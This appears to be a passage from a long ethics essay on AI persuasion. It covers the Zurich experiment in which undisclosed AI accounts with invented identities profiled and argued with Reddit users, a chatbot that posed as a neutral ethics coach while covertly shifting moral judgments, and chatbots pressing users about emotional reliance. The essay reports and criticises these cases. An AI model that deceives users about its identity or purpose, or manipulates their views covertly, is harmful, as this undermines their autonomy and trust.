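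Badano and Nuti rely on friends and relatives partly because people are better at persuading someone they know well. The case for soft containment between friends does not transfer to software without further argument, though a company could say that a chatbot that remembers years of conversations has the same advantage. A friend who presses too hard may lose the friendship, and the person she is pressing knows her well enough to answer back about her own failings, while a chatbot's operator takes no such risk.

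### Misogyny in schools

In December 2025 the British government announced plans to train teachers in England to spot misogyny among their pupils and to send the pupils who cause most concern on courses about it. The courses aim to change the values of pupils who have not asked for this, and some of the boys on them will never hurt anyone. But they are a poor precedent for correcting adults, because Mill's harm principle does not apply to children.

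Mill used society's power over children as an argument for leaving adults alone. He wrote that society has "absolute power" over people throughout their early years, and that it has itself to blame if it lets many of them grow up unable to respond to reasons. A government that has schooled a boy for more than a decade therefore has less excuse for managing his opinions when he is thirty.

Mill's limits on what a state may teach about disputed subjects still apply under the exemption. Teaching boys not to threaten or humiliate girls is well within those limits, but teaching them that mothers of young children should or should not go out to work is outside them, because informed people disagree about it.

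## The Zurich experiment on Reddit and contested opinions

On r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders any part of the opinion awards the commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there to test how well language models persuade people. Many of the opinions the accounts argued against were contested, and few threatened anyone. It is easier to condemn the experiment than to identify which of its features made it wrong.

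### Accounts with invented lives

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each new post one of three kinds of reply. A generic reply used only the post's text. A personalised reply also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of ten minutes to three hours.

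The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that they argued about pit bulls, living with one's parents and diversity programmes. They also argued that there was some merit in the theory that a controlled demolition brought down the World Trade Center. Other researchers were using chatbots to weaken beliefs of this kind.

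Many of the accounts used invented life stories. In *META*, the community's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. About 43% claimed an identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. The Zurich researchers said a member of their team had reviewed every comment for harmful content, so a person presumably approved the invented rape victim's story.

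The profiling was also deceptive. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for the model that guessed people's characteristics. The instructions said that the users had given informed consent, though none had, and that the model should not worry about privacy.

According to the draft, personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The figures for personalised and generic comments are too close to show any benefit from profiling. The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not assign posts at random to human commenters, and they dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they commented on from the analysis because the posts had since disappeared. A delta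 records only that someone publicly acknowledged a good argument, and nobody checked what the posters believed a month later.

### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed the community on 26 April. They said they would have refused permission if anyone had asked, because the community was "a decidedly human space" that did not allow undisclosed AI. The researchers apologised for breaking that rule but maintained that the importance of the subject justified it. They argued that the study could show how people would respond to a malicious actor only if those people were unaware of the AI.

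The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024, when its stated aim was to investigate whether AI could reduce polarisation. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers had told the committee they would use arguments based on values, but later switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

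The university at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised to the community for the distress and permanently stopped using the data. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, although the draft had presented users' failure to notice the bots as a sign that such bots could blend in.

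### What was wrong with it

The accounts posted lies, the posters had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and changing their opinions would not have prevented any violence. Someone who thinks only preventing harm can justify such influence will condemn the experiment, but so will someone who cares only about lying or only about consent. The case therefore gives little support to harm prevention as the limit.

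The experiment is also an awkward example of an unrequested programme, because the posters had asked strangers to change their minds, which Mill's Mormons never did. But they had not asked for an argument from a machine that used their old posts and made up a past for itself. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator said that the community gladly helped researchers who asked first, but that these researchers had manipulated its members instead of just observing data.

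The critics said little about whether the opinions were harmless. The moderators' complaints were about consent, impersonation, profiling and the lack of a proper ethics review. This is only weak evidence about what mattered to them, since people who have caught someone lying already have enough reason to object.

The invented identities are worse than the pseudonyms almost everyone on Reddit uses, because some arguments depend on who is making them. This answers a reader of the Retraction Watch article who asked why it mattered who wrote the words if they had an effect. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen firsthand how talk of "men vs women" hurt vulnerable people. A reader who believed this had a reason to change her mind, but the reason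 was false and she could not check it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that distinction, many of the comments were manipulation.

The researchers did appeal to a kind of harm prevention, since knowing how people respond to secret bots might help protect them from malicious ones. But that benefit would come from the data, and would be the same whether the posters' opinions got better or worse. A less intrusive method was also available, since OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the community's discussions, without involving anyone who had not consented.

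Harm to others also counts against the researchers. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the community could do its work without that trust. Mill's principle would let Reddit's users demand that the experiment stop because it damaged a community they had built together. This argument supports restraining persuaders who cause harm, which is different from requiring every persuader to prevent harm.

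### The same accounts with one feature changed

Suppose the accounts had been clearly labelled as AI, claimed no personal experiences, read nobody's posting history and posted with the moderators' permission. People who wanted counterarguments would have received some from a source they could easily ignore. It is hard to see who would have been wronged, even though the opinions being challenged would have been no more dangerous than in the actual experiment. Such persuasion therefore cannot be wrong merely because there is no harm to prevent.

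The label would have to disclose the chatbot's purpose as well as the fact that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 with a label that identified the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points when a notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but almost everyone in the experiment had realised that anyway. They did not know the chatbot's purpose, and about half the effect depended on that.

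In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, announcing the aim to persuade made little difference. Those conversations were about facts, and suspicion may weaken factual arguments less than arguments about opinions. But the two sets of results may not conflict, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the order to conceal the purpose along with the purpose itself, and learning of such an order would make most people wary.

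Suppose the accounts had kept their lies and profiles but approached only people who were planning violence. An account might pose as a disillusioned former fighter and describe invented regrets. Many critics of the Zurich experiment would probably accept this if it worked and an honest approach had failed, even though these targets would not have consented either. In such a case, preventing harm can excuse unfair means. It would not excuse everything the Zurich accounts did, because other people read comments on a public forum, and a rape victim might rely on advice from an invented trauma counsellor.

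The hardest variant involves no lies. Suppose the maker of a popular assistant announces that it supports legalising assisted dying, and the assistant argues for this whenever a user mentions the subject. Mill would permit it as open persuasion, but many people would object, not only opponents of assisted dying. A woman who had asked how to make her dying father comfortable might well be appalled to receive an argument for legalisation.

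The objection to this seems to depend on whether the question is contested. A defender of the harm limit could say instead that it is wrong because opposing assisted dying threatens nobody. But hardly anyone would mind an assistant that openly corrected everyone who thought the Earth was flat, though that would avert no violence either. Millions of people would mind a great deal if an assistant argued against abortion at every opportunity, even though it could say that it was trying to prevent killing.

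Even so, arguing for one side of a contested question is not always objectionable. Newspapers do it every day, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns were experimenting with AI texting before the midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters. People expect a campaign to take its own side. A general assistant is different because people choose it for help with things like recipes and tax returns, not for its politics, and may come to depend on it. If it is also persuasive enough, its influence may begin to give it power over them.

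### How far models move political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study led by Kobi Hackenburg, was probably the largest public test when it appeared. According to Simon, more than 42,000 people in Britain argued about politics with 19 models, and their views moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Models that supplied more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring replies to individuals added little, as in the Zurich data.

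In a study published in *Nature* the same year, Lin and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects were several times as large as those of typical political adverts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, on policies the debaters had chosen and researched. Relative to a neutral chat, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI by about 12.9. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans.

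The advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This is partly reassuring, since it suggests that the AI won by supplying more information, without needing a trick people cannot resist. But nobody can check 294 words of claims as fast as a model produces them. The effects also extend to what people do. AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour.

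Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a covert chatbot that was otherwise much closer to the one-sided assistant. Over eight weeks, it argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation probably had a larger effect because it was entirely about the policy, whereas most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy.

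Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into the kind of conversations those experiments set up. Tadepalli likewise found no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. But even a small effect could decide a close referendum. If a covert assistant with 50 million users changed the minds of one in a hundred of them on the question, that would be half a million people. A weak effect would not excuse the secrecy either, just as the false claims posted from the Zurich accounts would have been lies even if they had persuaded no one.

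There is less evidence about moral values than about policies, but one experiment is troubling. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an act was on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot was instructed to present itself as a neutral ethics coach and to push the rating without revealing the direction. It pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and chose a direction at random when someone gave a 5. Nobody had decided that the new ratings were more correct. This comes close to the case of the operator who could argue a woman into or out of mountaineering at will, and according to the paper's title, the changes lasted.

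### Developers' rules on steering opinion

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, forbids a model from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". It counts selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as steering, along with psychological manipulation. By default, the model should be objective and describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly. These rules appear under the heading of seeking the truth together with the user, so they rest partly on neutrality and partly on the user's freedom to decide.

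Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side. Under it, Claude should normally give balanced information on contested questions and should not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Claude should also protect people's ability to reason for themselves, partly because a system that talks to so many people could affect a whole society by nudging each of them towards its own views. The constitution treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. The Zurich accounts and the neutral ethics coach would both fail this test.

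On matters of opinion, both companies' rules mainly distinguish contested questions from settled ones. A model may tell someone that the Earth is not flat, but by default it should not campaign on assisted dying. Neither company makes the harmfulness of a user's opinion the condition for arguing with it, though harm matters a great deal elsewhere in both documents, for example in deciding when to refuse help with a weapon. Most people would probably react to the imaginary assistants in a way that agrees with these rules, but that doesn't prove the companies are right. The companies also have a commercial reason to avoid offending the many customers who would disagree with a model's position on a contested question.

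The rules give less protection when the agenda is someone else's rather than the model's. Businesses that build on these models can change many of the defaults, and Anthropic's constitution allows them to request one-sided arguments, such as for debating practice. It does not let them use Claude to manipulate users against their own interests or have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. But such rules depend on what the model can know about its situation. The Zurich researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and claimed in their profiling instructions that everyone had consented. A model cannot check such a claim, so the limits also have to bind the people who write the instructions.

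### Unavoidable influence and influence as an aim

A critic may say that no answer on a contested question is wholly neutral. An assistant explaining the law on ending a terminally ill patient's life has to call the practice "assisted dying" or "assisted suicide", and each term favours a side. It also has to put one argument first and decide which minority views to mention. Declining to discuss the subject tends to favour the existing law. Even calling a question contested means taking a position, because some people on each side think no reasonable person could disagree with them. The critic concludes that if the assistant will influence people anyway, its makers may as well influence them for the better.

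Unavoidable framing is different from deliberate persuasion. A doctor who explains two treatments has to frame them somehow, but she does something quite different if she chooses her words to get more patients to choose surgery. If an AI system's answer on assisted dying favours one side, a developer that wants balance can ask supporters and opponents whether it states their case fairly and rewrite it if either side says no, while a developer that wants to convert people will count the same bias as a success and train the system to increase it.

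This reply is weaker from the user's point of view. An unintended lean can move as many people as a campaign, and it may run in the same direction on every subject if it comes from the model's training text. Even well-meaning developers therefore have to look for such leans, publish what they find and correct them where they can. If a company knows that its assistant moves people towards one side and doesn't correct this because it likes the result, it can no longer call the influence unavoidable.

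## Chatbots that discourage self-regarding choices

When a chatbot shows a suicidal user a helpline number, it is trying to influence someone who did not ask for this, and hardly anyone objects. People therefore accept some unrequested influence that is meant to protect the user rather than others, which weakens step 2 of the argument. How much it does so depends on whether offering help counts as trying to change someone's values, and whether the reasons for offering it also apply to choices that are merely unusual, such as preferring a chatbot's company to that of people.

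### How crisis referral works

ThroughLine was matching distressed users with helplines before it turned to extremism. By April 2026 it had a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to Reuters, and AI companies sent it users whom they had flagged as at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. (Domestic violence differs from the other two because someone else is harming the user.)

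On Claude.ai, a small separate model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Anthropic has it flag fictional scenarios too. When it flags a conversation, a banner lists local helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that users can dismiss the banner, that their choice does not harm their accounts, and that the banner does not reappear for about two hours afterwards. The helplines never see the conversation. ChatGPT displays a similar message. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the pages someone visits in the company's Atlas browser can also trigger it, which is more intrusive because a person reading a page has not told anyone anything.

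Anthropic would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. That policy is easier to defend here than for extremism, because a larger share of the people flagged would be flagged correctly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The imaginary detector for planned violence caught 99% of people planning it and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. If it were equally accurate for suicidal intent, then among 100 million users it would flag about 148,500 people who had shown signs of it and about 99,850 who had not. About three in five flags would be correct, compared with one in a thousand for planned violence. Real detectors do worse, and OpenAI warns that its estimate may change a good deal. But the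 policy is also easier to defend because mistakenly offering someone a helpline doesn't accuse them of anything.

Adults can now agree in advance to a stronger intervention. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets a user name a friend or relative to be notified if he may be in danger. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case and, if they agree that the risk is serious, send the contact a short notice without any of the conversation. The user may resent this at the time, but he chose the feature when he was calmer and could have cancelled it at any time.

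### What referral achieves

Both companies' guides say that crisis counselling reduces distress, and OpenAI's adds that it can stop people from acting on suicidal thoughts. Neither guide names a study. Even if both are right, counselling only helps people who reach a counsellor, so a banner's value also depends on how many people who see it make contact, and how many of them would have done so anyway.

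Anthropic's published tests measure how often the chatbot replies in the way Anthropic thinks best, but not what happens to users. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately in 86% of simulated longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts a death that shows one limit of referral. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Advice to find a therapist would have added little, because she had one. Someone who could act needed to know, and a trusted contact might have met that need if she had signed up for one.

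The case for referral therefore resembles the case for search adverts against extremism. Nobody has shown how much referral achieves, but it imposes very little burden and might prevent harm as grave as any.

An automated message does little harm only while it is openly labelled as automated. An article from the Social Science Research Council warns that when AI edits or shapes a crisis counsellor's replies, it can erode trust and put people off seeking help later. A labelled banner makes it clear that software produced it, but someone who believes she is confiding in a volunteer doesn't know that software is shaping the replies.

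### An offer of help and a change of values

The user's own good is evidently reason enough to show the banner, since nobody would withhold it from a man with no relatives. Suicide also devastates other people, and a parent of small children has duties to them of exactly the kind Mill thought society could enforce.

A better defence of the harm limit is that a referral doesn't try to change a person's values. The banner tells someone where to find help without arguing with them. Even the chatbot is not supposed to argue much. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes an example of a bad reply, which tells a suicidal user that there are many great things to live for. The recommended reply acknowledges the user's feelings and suggests people to contact. Referring someone to help is different from warning them of a danger, and both are different from trying to change what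 they want.

These distinctions are less clear for eating disorders. When a user asks how to starve herself without anyone noticing, the *Model Spec* recommends warning her that starvation is neither healthy nor sustainable, and offering to suggest other ways to get what she wants. This reply does not dispute her wish to lose weight. But treatment for anorexia often does try to weaken that wish, so a referral may send her to someone who will try to change a value that mainly affects herself. Most people accept this as well. That counts against step 2, though less than it might, because an adult usually has to agree to treatment before it starts, so only the offer is unrequested.

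### OpenAI and emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to respond differently to emotional reliance, which it defined as signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) reported 900 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% would be 1.35 million people.

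OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies, had clinicians review them, and trained the model accordingly. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader scored the updated GPT-5 at 97% compliance with the guides, up from 50% for the version released that August. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. The company estimated that failures in ordinary use had fallen by about 80%.

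These are big changes in what ChatGPT tells people, but they don't show that anyone saw more of their friends or was better off for it. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health subjects they rated, so some of the responses counted as failures were open to dispute.

In OpenAI's sample conversation, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model replies that it is glad, but that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It adds that the user deserves connection with others, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply goes further than a referral because it encourages the user to change what they want.

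The evidence that such users are worse off is thin. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary of research from 2025, reports that chatbot use was associated with less socialising and more dependence, especially among people who spent longer chatting. But the randomised trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it could not separate the chatbot's effects from other influences, such as the season. Loneliness may also lead people to chat more.

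The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* points out that the October changes departed from an earlier effort to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. Within weeks, however, OpenAI released an update that made it warmer and more conversational, and Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could encourage unhealthy attachments. According to OpenAI, its later work on recognising risks that build up over time covers only self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out reliance.

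Anthropic has faced the same tension between warmth and candour. It trained its Haiku 4.5 model to push back more, but learned that users could find this excessive. It reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5, which corrected course in 10% of a set of older conversations that might have turned into flattery, compared with 37% for Haiku 4.5.

*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, which is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan considers this an admission that OpenAI could protect adults too and profits from not doing so. Mill's exemption for children explains why a company might restrict a fourteen-year-old's companion more than a forty-year-old's. But it doesn't justify letting software profess love to adults when its maker has no good reason to think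 the professions sincere, because they are dishonest whatever the user's age. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, in tests by the charity Common Sense Media, the teenage version's safeguards did not work as promised.

### A man who prefers a chatbot's company

Imagine a retired surveyor who lives alone. He pays his bills, phones his sister on Sundays, and spends most evenings talking to a chatbot about railways and the news. He used to go to a pub quiz but found it tiring. He knows that the chatbot is software and that heavy users may socialise less, and after a year he still prefers it.

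His old quiz team may miss him, but they had no right to his company on Tuesdays, so on Feinberg's definition he has not harmed them. One could argue instead that he is contributing to a cultural harm. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by OpenAI's then head of model behaviour, suggests that people's relationships with AI may shape how they relate to each other. It would matter if millions of people lost the habit of being patient with their neighbours, but this is so far only a possibility, and his evenings contribute almost nothing to it.

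Suppose he tells the chatbot what OpenAI's sample user told it, and gets the same reply. Mill would allow the reply, because it is open about its aim and a friend might well ask the same question. The chatbot's conduct is harder to defend if he answers that he has thought about it and the chatbot raises the matter again the next week. It is then acting against his stated wishes, and its conduct resembles the disrespectful persuasion Tsai describes, in which the persuader assumes that a person has not considered his own life.

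OpenAI's rules do not clearly let the surveyor end the discussion. The *Model Spec* tells the model to support a user's connection to the wider world, and forbids any relationship that undermines the "capacity or desire" for meaningful human contact. This rule is root-level, so users cannot override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such rules as mostly prohibitions on things like catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking. A model could obey the rule on human contact by never belittling the surveyor's friends and otherwise leaving him alone, but it could also interpret it as a reason to keep encouraging him to seek human contact.

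The company is more relaxed about other tastes. If a user likes anchovy ice cream, the model should chat about it and respect his taste. If he wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first asking him to justify it ethically. It would be odd for the model to help a man sell cigarettes without reproach but make him keep defending his quiet evenings.

### Stopping, warning and encouraging

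Three ideas might justify interfering with choices like these for the person's own good.

Mill imagined an officer who sees someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him. The officer may seize him and turn him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If there is only a risk, the officer should warn the person and let him decide, unless that person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

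Feinberg developed this into a general theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under his soft paternalism, the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially non-voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Ignorance, pressure, mental illness and passing states such as panic or drunkenness make a choice less voluntary. In his view, the graver and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice has to be before others must respect it.

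Raz went further in *The Morality of Freedom*. He thought that a state may promote valuable ways of living even among people whose choices are fully voluntary, as long as it avoids coercion. For example, it may subsidise these ways of living or make them easier to take up.

| Justification | Suicidal crisis | Anorexia | Settled preference for AI company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mill's bridge | Allows restraint if the person is in no state to reflect | Allows a warning, and more if illness prevents reflection | Allows a warning |
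| Feinberg's soft paternalism | Allows a delay to find out whether the choice is voluntary | Allows interference if there is good evidence of impairment | Allows nothing further, unless someone has manipulated him |
| Raz on valuable lives | Allows public support for helplines | Allows public support for treatment | Allows efforts to make human company more attractive |

Mill's bridge example is an imperfect fit for suicide, because the traveller doesn't know about the danger and the officer assumes he doesn't want to fall, whereas a suicidal person may want to die. Mill's case for intervening therefore has to rest on his exception for people who cannot reflect. Feinberg's theory handles suicide better. It requires a choice to die to be highly voluntary because death is irreversible, and choices made in a crisis rarely are. Either theory would permit physically holding a person back for a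 time, so a banner that the person can close is well within what they allow.

Anorexia is a harder case. A woman who has wanted to be thin for ten years may know the medical risks better than her friends do, so neither ignorance nor a passing mood explains her choice. One could argue that starvation has affected her thinking, or that the illness produced the value she places on thinness. But that argument is circular if the only evidence of impairment is that she ranks thinness above health. Buchanan's argument about extremists could be circular in the same way. A clinician would want independent evidence, such as her being unable to eat even on days when she has decided to. Such evidence is needed to force treatment on her, but not to tell her about a helpline.

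The surveyor easily passes Feinberg's test, since his choice is informed and he could go back to the quiz next week. He is entitled to a warning if he hasn't had one. Mill thought the law could require a label on poison because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what it is, and a companion app could carry a similar label, whose purpose would be fulfilled once he had read it.

The surveyor's case would change if the chatbot had helped to create his preference. The *Model Spec* gives an example of a bad reply to a user who feels like giving up on their friends, in which the chatbot agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on it instead. If the surveyor had heard that every evening for a year, his preference would be much less clearly his own. The remedy would be to stop the model from giving such replies and to tell him that it had given them.

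Only Raz's view could justify trying to change what the surveyor wants when nobody has misled him, but it supports a persuasive chatbot less than it first appears to. Raz believed that there are many good ways to live, some of them incompatible, and a fairly solitary old age with books and conversation may be one of them. He also objected to manipulation because it distorts how people form their goals. He was writing about governments, which have duties to their citizens and answer to them at elections. A council that acted on his view might fund a railway club with comfortable chairs, which would give the surveyor a better reason to go out than repeated remarks from his chatbot would.

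### Declining to supply a product

A company might answer that it has only decided not to sell an artificial girlfriend, as a pub owner may decide not to serve spirits, and isn't trying to change anyone. This answer is good but incomplete. The surveyor has no right to have OpenAI produce declarations of love for him, and other companies sell artificial companions. The company can refuse because it thinks the product is harmful or because it wants to avoid lawsuits, without needing a theory of the good life.

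But the answer covers only what the company stops its model from doing. The company can stop its model from claiming a special bond with a user, or from criticizing his friends, without having it tell him how to spend his evenings. In a similar example in the *Model Spec*, a user confesses romantic feelings to the model. The model responds warmly without returning the feelings, and says they are all right if they are not damaging the user's relationships or making him withdraw from what matters. The answer does not cover telling a contented man that he deserves more human connection. That would need Mill's permission for honest persuasion, which Mill gives on the condition that the listener decides.

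Refusing to supply something can also hurt people who have come to depend on it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some attached users began building their own versions as OpenAI prepared to withdraw the model in February 2026. A home-made copy may well have fewer safeguards than the original. Mill wrote that when someone has encouraged another person to plan around their continuing to act in a certain way, "a new series of moral obligations" arises, which other considerations may outweigh but nobody can ignore. He was thinking mainly of marriage, but a company that spent years making its product lovable is in a similar position. It may withdraw the product, but it owes its users notice and some help with the change.

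OpenAI's motives also complicate the answer. Platformer observes that while the company reduces emotional dependence among some distressed users, it will be trying to make everyone more dependent on its products for work, entertainment and browsing. OpenAI says it does not intend to optimise its models' responses for revenue or for time that does not benefit the user. But the company also judges what benefits the user, and it could easily regard four hours of work with ChatGPT as healthy and two hours of conversation as a sign of emotional dependence.

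Letting users decide would avoid much of this. OpenAI already lets adults choose in advance who should hear about a suicidal crisis. It could also let the surveyor tell the chatbot to drop the subject for good, or ask for a reminder if he mentions seeing nobody for a month, in which case the reminder would not be unrequested influence.
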